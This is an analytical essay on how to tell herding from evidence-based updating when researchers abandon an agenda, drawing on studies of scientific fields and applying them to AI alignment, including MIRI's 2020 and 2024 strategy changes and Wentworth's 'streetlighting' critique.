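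A shock common to a whole field should affect researchers who don't know each other as well as those who do, though not always to the same degree. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, discuss the long dominance in artificial intelligence of symbolic methods, which represent problems as explicit rules and logic. Their early successes drew interest and funding away from neural networks, but symbolic methods also suited computers with little power, storage or data. Neural networks became practical only when those limits eased. Researchers who switched then were reacting to a change that everyone in the field could see, so two who had never met could easily have switched in the same year. The shift was also partly evidence-driven, because better hardware let researchers find out what the networks could do.

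### When a star scientist dies

A leading researcher's sudden death removes her influence from a field without giving others new information about the science, so if work in the field then changes, the reason must be something she had been doing or providing. A voluntary departure is harder to interpret because she may have left after learning something, and others may be responding to that as well as to the loss of her influence.

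Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, used this idea to study 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely, from a sample of 12,935 such stars. They compared the subfields around the dead scientists' work with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the affected subfields, while people who had never collaborated with the star published markedly more. The three researchers' 2015 working paper of the same title estimated the average increase at 8.6%. Many of these non-collaborators had not previously worked in the star's field. Their articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

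So the star's presence had affected who worked on what, although the death didn't change the evidence about the field. In the cascade model, people copy a leader's choice, but here outsiders stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues think they were reluctant to challenge the field's leadership. The working paper found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all impeded entry, and that outsiders entered only the subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas. A field with a dominant leader can therefore look unanimous partly because the people who would disagree are working elsewhere. When they arrive, the field changes direction through a composition effect.

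The decline among collaborators is harder to interpret. They had lost someone to follow, but perhaps also a co-author, a laboratory and a source of grants. A researcher who was rationally copying the star wouldn't leave the agenda just because the star died, since the death isn't evidence about the agenda's worth. The decline therefore fits dependence on the star's resources at least as well as imitation.

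Smaller fields have few sudden deaths, but their leaders do take parental leave, fall ill or accept government posts. An observer can check whether work on the leader's agenda changes afterwards, provided the stated reason for the absence is the real one. A single case is unlikely to show much. If outsiders publish 50 papers a year in a subfield, an increase of 8.6% is about four papers, while chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction. Azoulay and colleagues could detect an increase that small because they studied hundreds of deaths.

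### How far a subfield's ideas travel

Another way to look for a closed circle of followers is to check who cites the work. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* for 28,504 biomedical subfields, with nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations. They compare popular but fragile ideas to market bubbles. They hypothesize that an idea popular only among closely connected researchers may not survive wider scrutiny, and that attention to it is more likely to collapse.

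To build a subfield, the researchers started from one paper and used PubMed's similarity algorithm to collect related articles. They then placed every paper in two 100-dimensional spaces. In the social space, papers are close together if their authors tend to collaborate with each other or with the same people. In the scientific space, papers are close together if professional indexers have assigned them similar subject terms. The distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

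For each year, Kang and colleagues averaged the distances between the subfield's articles and all the papers that cited them in that year or the year before. In the social space, a low average means that most citations came from people close to the original authors, while a high average means that strangers were using the work too.

A collapse is a sudden fall in citations. The score for each subfield and year took the change in yearly citations from two years earlier, subtracted the subfield's average change, and divided the result by the standard deviation of its changes. A year counted as a collapse if its score was in the lowest 0.5% of all values, which meant below −2.64. For example, if a subfield's two-year changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 20 citations, a fall of 53 would qualify. Later changes also had to be negative on average, so that a brief dip would not count.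 A subfield that peaked in 2019, the last year of data, could not qualify. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, collapsed.

Kang and colleagues ranked subfields by social diffusion against others of the same age in the same year. At age 20, 77.5% of the least diffused tenth had avoided collapse, compared with 86.3% of the middle group and 90.9% of the most diffused tenth. In a model that adjusted for age, size, growth and citations, among other things, subfields one standard deviation below average in social diffusion had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above. The same gap in scientific diffusion was associated with about 50% higher odds. They explain the difference by arguing that a breast cancer treatment is no less effective because it is irrelevant to heart disease, whereas a finding that only one circle of researchers can use is suspect.

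### Heart stem cells and cancer immunotherapy

Two well-known papers illustrate the contrast. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported that the heart contains many stem cells, which might repair damaged muscle. In 2000 a team that included Tasuku Honjo published an early paper on how the body restrains its immune responses, and it laid some of the groundwork for modern cancer immunotherapy.

| | Heart stem cells | Cancer immunotherapy |
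| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
| Share of these in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Correlation between a citing paper's social distance and the years since publication | 0.005 | 0.470 |
| The same correlation for scientific distance | 0.029 | 0.482 |

The immunotherapy paper gained attention slowly, but from increasingly distant teams and topics. Honjo and James Allison won a Nobel Prize for this line of research in 2018. Anversa's paper was popular almost immediately, but the papers citing it did not come from more distant teams or topics over time.

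Anversa also had a lot of power over his field. He and his collaborators sat on the editorial boards of major heart journals and on panels that reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Other researchers could not replicate the early experiments. He was forced out of Harvard in 2015, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended that journals retract more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. Citations to the subfield fell sharply around the same time, and the drop also hurt researchers who had studied heart regeneration more rigorously.

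Kang and colleagues also found that, across all the subfields, collapse was more likely where elite scientists had written a larger share of the papers and where more of the federal funding went to their collaborators. They suggest that dominant scientists' early findings attract too much enthusiasm, and that others then try to generalise the results and fail.

### Whether narrow diffusion is a sign of herding

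A narrow circle of citing authors does not by itself show herding, because people in such a field may still be responding to evidence. In the heart stem cell case, the study's leading example of a bubble, researchers outside Anversa's network tested the claims, the experiments failed, and investigators found evidence of fraud. People who left for those reasons were updating on evidence.

Herding may still explain how the subfield grew. Researchers may have rushed into heart stem cells because prominent people were there, and later left because they saw the failed replications. The narrowness of an agenda's earlier audience can be a sign that people joined by copying others, but it isn't evidence that they left for the same reason. As for why they left, it suggests at most that the agenda had less evidence behind it than its popularity implied, so a modest negative result could reasonably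 have driven many people out.

The survival figures also do not supply the likelihood ratio needed to tell updating from herding. They give the probability of collapse for narrow and broad subfields. An observer would need to know how often the audience was narrow in collapses that came from evidence and how often it was narrow in collapses that came from copying, and nobody has sorted the 4,480 collapses by cause. The index is only a modest predictor of collapse. More than three quarters of the narrowest subfields had not collapsed by age 20, and when the three groups' figures are combined, only about one in six of the subfields that had collapsed by then came from the narrowest tenth.

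A fall in citations doesn't show that a subfield was wrong, either. People also stop citing a result when it becomes common knowledge, or when a better tool replaces the old one. Kang and colleagues find that collapsed subfields were less likely to contribute to clinical applications, so success probably doesn't explain most collapses. But a subfield can fall sharply only if it was popular first, and those that collapsed had previously received more citations than expected. If that early popularity was largely luck, some would have fallen back to a normal level anyway.

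Funding is another possible cause. In the collapsed subfields, the number of new grants that papers acknowledged peaked about seven years before the collapse. Kang and colleagues stress that funding declined slowly afterwards, and more than 80% of these subfields still acknowledged new grants. But the early peak means funding was already shrinking while citations held up. Grant panels may have noticed problems before other researchers did, which would be updating. Alternatively, a change in funders' priorities may have reduced the work, and citations fell later because fewer people were left to write papers.

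Kang and colleagues included two controls in the same study that bear more directly on following and evidence. Their subfields come from the data on star scientists' deaths. If stars sustain subfields because others follow them, a star's death should make collapse more likely. But after a death, the odds of collapse were 13% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a confidence interval from 26% lower to 3% higher. This counts against the idea that attention collapses when followers lose their leader, though the model also holds citations and diffusion constant, and a death could have acted through those. Retractions did not clearly predict collapse either, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

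All 28,504 subfields grew out of papers by elite scientists, so the results may not apply to fields without elite scientists. Kang and colleagues also concede that small, dense networks may be essential for starting risky projects, and that a bubble can come from honest enthusiasm. A three-year-old agenda may have a narrow audience only because it is new.

### Ideas that outsiders can't read

Work may also stay within a small group of researchers because outsiders don't understand it. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, traced new biomedical concepts from the papers that introduced them to those that used them within ten years, and measured how far apart the abstracts were in meaning. By this measure, concepts introduced in 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than those introduced in 1980. The language used to introduce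 concepts also became more technical over that period.

Concepts that appeared in plainer language spread more widely. Those with a share of common words one standard deviation higher had a breadth 19% of a standard deviation greater. The difference was about two thirds as large when Berkes and Gaetani compared only concepts from the same subject and year. Plainly written concepts could be more general, so Berkes and Gaetani also compared adoption of the same concept across fields. Researchers were over five percentage points more likely to adopt a concept if the words in its original abstracts were one standard deviation more familiar to their field. The concept's quality can't explain this difference, because the concept is the same in every field.

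A narrow audience could therefore mean that a subject is difficult and its papers are hard to read, with no copying involved, but this explanation has limits. Berkes and Gaetani measure distances between texts, which resemble Kang and colleagues' scientific distances more than their social ones, and social distance predicted collapse better. Difficult language also doesn't obviously explain why a subfield's citations would drop suddenly. Kang and colleagues compared subfields with others in the same year, so the general trend towards technical writing can't have produced their result.

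Looking for outsiders who could understand an agenda but still didn't use it can partly separate the two explanations. In AI research, for example, groups that work on neighbouring problems with similar models can usually understand each other's papers. If they ignore an agenda that is popular among its founders' former colleagues, the reason probably isn't that the agenda is too difficult.

### Agreement inside a close community

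Kang and colleagues measure attention, but agreement within a close community can also be less reliable. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans checked this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), using 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared the claims with a large set of experiments that robots had performed without regard to published findings. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

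Two papers on the same claim reached the same conclusion 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not, so disagreement was about ten times as common between independent teams. Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since a team that carefully repeats its own method should get the same answer, but it adds little evidence if the method is faulty.

Danchev and colleagues then measured how centralised the research community was for each of 2,493 claims that at least two papers had studied. In a centralised community, a few people appear as authors on most of the papers, and everyone else appears on only one or two. Claims that many papers supported were about 45% more likely to replicate if the community was decentralised. Widely supported claims that only a centralised community had studied were about as likely to replicate as claims that had appeared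 in a single paper. Single-paper claims matched the robots' results about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

These are correlations, and centralised communities may differ in other ways. They also used similar methods and cited the same earlier research, so the study can't show that shared authors, rather than shared methods, were the problem. The distinction makes little difference to someone observing a research shift. If five groups with overlapping staff and the same software all report that a method has failed, they may all have made the same mistake, and the same is true of their earlier reports that it worked.

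Duede and Evans explain why researchers tend not to notice their own herding. People need to share methods and know each other somewhat to trust one another's results. But the more they share, the less evidence each confirmation adds, even as it makes them feel more certain. Members of a close group can therefore be sincerely confident in their reasons for leaving an agenda and still have little independent evidence for them. Unlike in reputational herding, they need not be worried about their reputations, and they may not even know that they are following anyone.

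### How many groups eight groups are worth

A standard formula from statistics puts a number on this. Suppose that n groups each estimate an agenda's worth with the same typical error, and that any two groups' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of their estimates is

(variance of one estimate) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the groups were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would shrink in proportion to n. With correlated errors, the average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent groups:

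effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight groups whose judgments correlate at 0.5 count as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent groups. If the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 4.7. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred groups count as slightly less than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation.

If each group's departure from a research agenda would double the odds that the agenda is bad, eight independent departures would multiply the odds by 256. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight departures are equivalent to about 1.78 independent ones and multiply the odds by only about 3.4. If the later groups were following others in a cascade, only the departures before the cascade started should count.

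In the formula, r is the correlation between the groups' errors. Eight good groups will often agree because they are all right, so an observer can't estimate r from how closely they agree about the agenda in question. She needs past cases in which the truth later became clear. Suppose two groups each judged 40 earlier agendas and were each wrong about ten. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about the same agenda about two or three times. If they were both wrong six times, the correlation is about 0.47. Few fields keep such records, so in practice she has to guess r from shared authors, training, code and funders.

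The same caution applies to the research on this subject, because the sociologist James Evans is an author of the diffusion study, the replication study and the essay on collective certainty. If the errors in those three works correlate at 0.5, they count as one and a half independent works.

Since r is mostly guesswork, asking what one more group would add is often more useful. A ninth group that correlates with the first eight at 0.5 raises the effective number only from 1.78 to 1.80, while one with no connection to the others raises it by 1, if the observer weights it correctly. One departure by a group in another country, with its own code and no shared students, can therefore be stronger evidence about an agenda than several more departures from the same circle.

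## Public reasons for dropping an agenda, and what researchers say in surveys

Groups that leave an agenda sometimes publish their reasons. Models of herding suggest that visible reasons weaken cascades, because others can respond to those reasons rather than to the departure itself. But a group that followed the crowd also wants a respectable explanation, and may sincerely believe the one it gives. A published explanation is therefore evidence of updating only to the extent that a group following the crowd would have struggled to write it.

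### Explanations that are hard to imitate

A group's explanation for dropping an agenda is more informative if it names particular results, because readers can look them up. But a group that is following others can also do this, by citing whichever negative result everyone else is citing. Readers can check whether the result concerns the method the group used and whether it appeared before the group stopped its experiments.

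A group's stated reason for stopping is better evidence if the group said in advance what would make it stop. Suppose ten groups announce in January that they will stop if their method hasn't beaten a simple baseline by December. Five methods succeed and five fail. If four of the failing groups stop and only one of the successful ones does, the criteria seem to have guided the decisions. If four of each stop, something else guided them. A single group's decision is much weaker evidence. A follower that would have stopped anyway has an even chance of having failed its criterion, so a stop after a failure only about doubles the odds that the group was updating on evidence. Followers can also set a vague criterion, such as "enough progress", and declare it unmet whenever others leave.

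A group that drops an agenda can also say what result would make it return. A group that left because others did is really waiting for others to return. It is unlikely to publish that, but it can easily name a result that nobody will ever produce. The statement therefore becomes informative only if someone later produces the result. If the group then returns while everyone else stays away, it was probably not following anyone.

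Finally, when critics question a group's reasons for dropping an agenda, a group that did the work can answer with details the critics lacked, while a follower has to take its answers from the group it followed. But if everyone has already left the agenda, a follower may face no critics, so an unchallenged explanation is weak evidence that the group did the work itself.

### MIRI drops its main programme in 2020

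The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment. In 2017 it started several lines of research into new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

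This explanation has few of the features above. Soares named no particular result, and he was unsure whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the theory. Part of the reason was a sense that the work was too slow, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. MIRI cited no criterion set beforehand, and a year earlier it had reported "steady progress" along with disappointment at the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected, but outsiders could not see what MIRI had expected. The nearest thing to a condition for returning was the possibility that someone might find and correct mistakes in MIRI's approach, which some staff stayed on to try to do.

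Other details in the same update are better evidence against herding than the reasons MIRI gave. MIRI remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected its next directions to differ from the popular ones, whereas groups that herd usually move toward what others are already doing. It also had not run out of money. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, against a forecast of $6.8 million, and donors had given enough that it skipped its usual winter fundraiser.

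The pandemic's influence is harder to rule out. Much of the staff moved to rural areas in March 2020, and MIRI credited the new arrangements with faster feedback and more changes of direction. Dropping this agenda was the biggest of those changes. A common shock may therefore have affected when MIRI stopped, even if it wasn't the reason.

MIRI's leaders probably did update on evidence, but only they had that evidence. An outsider can learn from the announcement that two well-informed people lost hope, but not how much this should count against the agenda, because if the problem was poor execution, a different team might still succeed.

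### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's next major change is easier to check. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained hope that governments might act.

The second reason rests on public events. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Senator Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Anyone can verify these events. However, the forum was recent when Bourgon wrote and the shift had begun in 2023, so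 the forum may only have confirmed a decision MIRI had already made. MIRI's response to other people isn't herding in this case, because a receptive public makes a communications campaign worth running.

The first reason remains a judgement. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, which bears on how much time is left but not on whether any line of alignment research was failing. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) again gave slow progress as its reason, this time for alignment research in general as well as its own programme. This consistency over four years is mild evidence against herding, since a follower's reasons would tend to change with what others said. But the claim that progress is too slow is difficult to test unless someone also specifies what rate would be sufficient.

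The 2024 update also includes a dissent from someone at MIRI, who thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. This person also expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years. Publishing the dissent gave readers an argument to weigh against the decision. One critic commenting on the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage other people from doing technical research.

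### An agenda that faded without a statement

Something similar may already have happened to agent foundations, the attempt to understand mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason. According to Bourgon's history, MIRI began focusing on it in 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to the directions it would drop three years later, and in 2021 and 2022 it supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. Bourgon names no result that prompted these shifts.

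Public reasons for dropping an agenda are even scarcer outside MIRI. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, reported that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module. The commenter thought the course now steered people towards experimental work at AI companies, but gave no reason for the change.

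Another commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, offered an explanation that amounts to herding. The commenter said that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. If so, they misread the announcement. MIRI had given up on the directions it started in 2017, but in the same update it praised continuing work on agent foundations, such as Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment.

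Others in the discussion thought that the field had learned something. One called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" because it assumed unlimited computing power and a sharp boundary between an agent and the world, and said the success of neural networks in the 2010s had shown that these assumptions didn't fit. Someone pointed out in reply that the mathematics of machine learning also idealises computing power, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones who had tried to do without the boundary. Both sides were arguing about the agenda's worth, and neither said who left, when, or why.

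| | MIRI, 2020 | MIRI, 2024 | Agent foundations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reason | Progress too slow | Technical work too slow, governments more receptive | Commenters disagree |
| Particular results | None | Public events and new AI models | None with a date |
| Criterion set beforehand | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| What would reverse it | Finding and correcting mistakes in the approach | No specific condition | No specific condition |
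| What outsiders could check | Budget and later direction, but not the research | The events, but not the judgement about technical work | Course contents and publications |

### Wentworth's argument that the field drifts towards easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) took the field's drift towards easy problems as given and tried to explain it. He argued that most of the field is "streetlighting", like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. This explanation requires neither herding nor a change in anyone's estimate of what matters.

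The largest part of his explanation is selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the truth. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure how much his work matters.

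A calculation with invented numbers shows how much selection alone can shift a field. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem every year and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 30% of those on the hard problem make enough progress to continue, compared with 80% on the easy one. The numbers eventually settle at 50 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71 people on the hard problem and 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 on the easy one. The hard problem's share falls from one half to 22%, although newcomers still choose it as often as before and nobody has copied anybody. The calculation doesn't include the importance of either problem, so the result would be the same if the easy problem were the right one to work on. Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model allows for this.

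Wentworth also thinks individuals flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, reaches the core of a hard problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She then finds a justification, or just relies on the people around her, who treat her work as useful. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

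Employers can also select which ideas get adopted. In another of his examples, the head of an AI company wants to race towards AGI and hears from two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, and the other's views can be stretched to permit it. The company adopts the second thinker's views. Employees who later take up that agenda might seem to have been persuaded by its arguments, when the company had chosen it because it was convenient.

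### Replies to Wentworth

The best reply to Wentworth concerns his confidence about which work is hard and important. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, Leo Gao compared him with the language researchers who long insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of language. Much of what the field dismissed as superficial turned out to be progress. Wentworth answered that he did not mind a field in which most work is poor, but that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that the same had been true in AI more broadly, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale.

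The two partly agreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Wentworth thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. This is a substantial concession, because interpretability produces plenty of tangible results. An observer therefore has to judge the work itself before treating a move towards tractable work as a sign of streetlighting.

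Another commenter objected to the story of Alice, arguing that the known theoretical objections to eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out a workable patchwork of methods, so she may have given up at the first difficulty. Someone else pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, and guessed that persisting with doomed approaches had done as much harm as streetlighting. When LessWrong users later reviewed the best posts of 2024, one reviewer similarly argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is just sensible prioritisation. Another found his points about both streetlighting and flinching insightful.

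Wentworth's claim about recruitment holds up least well. A commenter with figures from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, reported that only about 20% of participants in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers service 80,000 Hours. MATS is only one route into the field, but it is a large part of what he was describing.

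Some testimony supports the selection model. One junior researcher wrote that they would have stopped churning out papers sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. One commenter doubted that flinching happens, arguing that people who present new difficulties tend to win approval. Another replied that five years earlier people had openly admitted to avoiding the real problems because they needed an income. These anecdotes can't show how common either pattern is.

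Following newcomers from their first project would give better evidence. If selection causes the drift, newcomers should be spread more evenly across hard and easy problems than people with five years' experience, and those who leave hard problems should be the ones with few results, whether or not their friends have left. If newcomers already mostly choose easy problems, a more likely cause is flinching from hard problems, imitation or good judgement.

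Another test is whether researchers with two years of unconditional funding stay on hard problems more often than similar researchers who must reapply every six months. Neither test would show that the drift is harmful. Showing harm would require having independent judges rate each project's importance without knowing who received funding, and then finding that funders reward output regardless of those ratings.

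### How reasons spread without evidence

Researchers in a field can also repeat a reason many times without much evidence for it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this for one medical claim. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, was also produced in, and damaged, the muscle fibres of people with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis.

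Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. Only ten of the most relevant papers had data on whether the molecules were present as the claim required. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

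The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The same laboratory wrote those four and two of the critical papers, so people were ignoring the critical papers because of their findings rather than because of who wrote them. The laboratory itself never cited one of its two critical papers again, though it made 104 citations to other papers with data.

| | Supportive | Critical |
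| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with data | 4 | 6 |
| Citations in the whole network by 2007 | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations by 2007 | 220,553 | 28 |

The number of chains can grow far faster than the number of citations. If ten papers cite one review, and the review cites four papers with data, those 14 citations create 40 chains that reach the data. In Greenberg's network, 95% of chains ran through four reviews that contained no new data and came from one research group. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains grew 777-fold.

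Some reasons also changed as they spread. Greenberg found 27 papers that discussed whether the protein builds up before other damage appears. Later authors stated as fact that it does, citing papers that had only suggested it. Nine of the 37 supporting citations led to papers that did not mention the timing. Similar distortions appeared in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

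Greenberg suggests the belief may have been an information cascade, and notes that many authors may never have heard of the critical data. When he simulated a network in which supportive statements also acknowledged that data, five of the six critical papers became authorities too. This suggests selective citation was enough to produce the one-sided consensus. He studied how the belief spread, not whether it was true, and a study of one claim can't show how common the pattern is.

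Researchers can cite selectively without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist recalls giving talks for a year or two that cited three twin studies with similar results but left out a fourth that disagreed. She knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with its authors, but she noticed the omission only when she began writing a review.

### Tracing reasons back to data

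The network suggests a way to test the reasons people give for leaving an agenda. An observer follows each reason through its citations to someone's own data or an original argument. She then counts sources that share data, authors or methods as one, and looks for contrary results that nobody cites.

Suppose ten groups leave an agenda and all publish reasons. Six cite a blog post that describes experiment A, three cite a review that describes experiments A and B, and one cites its own test. The ten explanations therefore rest on at most three independent pieces of evidence.

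This test measures how much evidence the field had, not why each group left. If ten groups read experiment A carefully and found it convincing, all ten updated on evidence, even though they relied on the same experiment. Copied mistakes can help separate careful readers from followers. If several groups misreport experiment A in the same way as the blog post, they probably never read the original. A group probably did read it if it describes a flaw mentioned nowhere else or repeats the experiment on its own system.

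Citations can make a reason look better founded than it is. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who learn about an original paper from an intermediary but cite only the original. The six groups in the example could have cited experiment A directly, which would have left no record of the blog post's influence. *Micropublications* proposes a data format that lets authors cite individual claims and connects each claim to the data and methods behind it, which would make the links that are recorded easier to follow.

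Anyone who left agent foundations because MIRI had failed was relying on research that outsiders can't read and on an announcement about a different programme, so even ten such departures would add no evidence to what Soares had already reported.

### What surveys can add

Surveys can reach people who never published their reasons. Bourgon reports that in a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One person answered 52 years, which raised the mean a lot. If ten people had answered, the other nine would average 10.4 years.

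The poll fits MIRI's stated reason that too little time remained. It is weak evidence about how the staff reached their forecasts, because they work together and MIRI had already begun to change its strategy. They could have reached similar answers by weighing the same evidence or by listening to each other.

A more useful survey would ask researchers both what they think of an agenda and what they believe their colleagues think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one view but wrongly assume that most others hold another. If 60% of researchers consider an agenda promising but the average guess is 30%, reputational herding is possible, because researchers may be avoiding the agenda to escape disapproval that few of their colleagues would express.

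But a gap of this kind doesn't separate herding from updating. Both can occur with or without one.

| Why people are leaving | Own view of the agenda | Likely guess about colleagues | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public result convinced them | Poor | Poor | No |
| Their own unpublished failures convinced them | Poor | Good, at first | Yes |
| They are in an information cascade | Poor, with low confidence | Poor | No |
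| They fear for their reputations | Good | Poor | Yes |

The direction of the gap is more informative than its size. Researchers who leave an agenda they privately favour may be herding for the sake of their reputations. Those who privately doubt an agenda but assume others still believe in it may have learned something they haven't yet shared. A cascade produces no gap, so a survey could detect one only by also asking how confident people are and what their own evidence suggests.

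Low response rates can also create an apparent gap where none exists. Suppose 200 of a field's 500 researchers favour an agenda, and everyone correctly guesses that 40% do. If 80 supporters and only 60 of the other 300 researchers answer the survey, 57% of respondents will favour the agenda, 17 percentage points more than the share everyone guessed.

Informal impressions of what colleagues think are even less reliable. In the comments on Bourgon's update, one person inferred from the votes on his hostile remark that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's honesty as trusted it. Another replied that nearly everyone they had talked to, including people who disagreed with MIRI, considered it candid. Both were generalising from the people who happened to vote or talk to them.

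A single survey also can't show whether anyone's view changed, or whether mistaken guesses about colleagues' opinions affected what people worked on. To detect changes of view, the same researchers would have to answer the same questions before and after a shift. Telling a random half of them the true distribution of opinion between the two surveys would directly test the effect of mistaken guesses. If that half learned that their colleagues still favoured the agenda and then returned to it more often than the rest, their beliefs about colleagues had been keeping some of them away. Reputational fear and a cascade could both produce that result, since a colleague's private opinion is also evidence about the agenda.

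## Forum tags, citations and hiring in AI alignment

An observer who can't survey researchers can still count what they post, publish and get hired to do. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a server where researchers share papers, often before peer review. They used a language model to represent each title and abstract as numbers, and a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups by similarity. They named the groups after looking at the most prolific authors and most common words in each: alignment foundations, agent alignment, tool alignment (which covers systems such as language models that turn an input into an output), value alignment and AI governance.

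### A decline that never happened

Between 2017 and 2022, the field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. But the number of arXiv papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, so someone looking for a change of direction could easily have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up on formal papers.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected instead that the decline came from how they had collected the papers. They had started from an existing list of papers from 2020 and added later ones by hand. To check, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they already had from the other papers these cited, and ran it on papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Once they included the papers it picked out, the arXiv count rose about as fast as the forum count, which showed that the decline was an artefact of their collection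 method.

An artefact like this can also make a field seem to shift between topics when it hasn't. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Suppose a field produces 100 theoretical posts and 100 applied papers in one year, and 200 of each two years later. If the collection includes only 50 of the later papers, applied work seems to fall from 50% of the field to 20%, even though the number of applied papers doubled.

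The classifier used for the repair was also imperfect. Given one alignment paper and one comparison paper, it would rank the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It was also trained on the incomplete collection, so it may be more likely to miss papers on topics that became popular after 2019.

The five groups are not research agendas. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the number of groups is partly subjective, and that two articles with similar wording may not share a method or an agenda. A few people also wrote a large share of the articles in some groups. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the 988 articles on alignment foundations, so the group would have lost about a sixth of its output if he alone had changed topic. Counting authors as well as articles would show when a shift comes from only a few people.

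### AI posts take over LessWrong

LessWrong users label posts with tags. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the site's team, compares six core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. In 2021, no core tag applied to more than 30% of posts. From around April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same, so Rationality's share of posts fell even though its number of posts did not.

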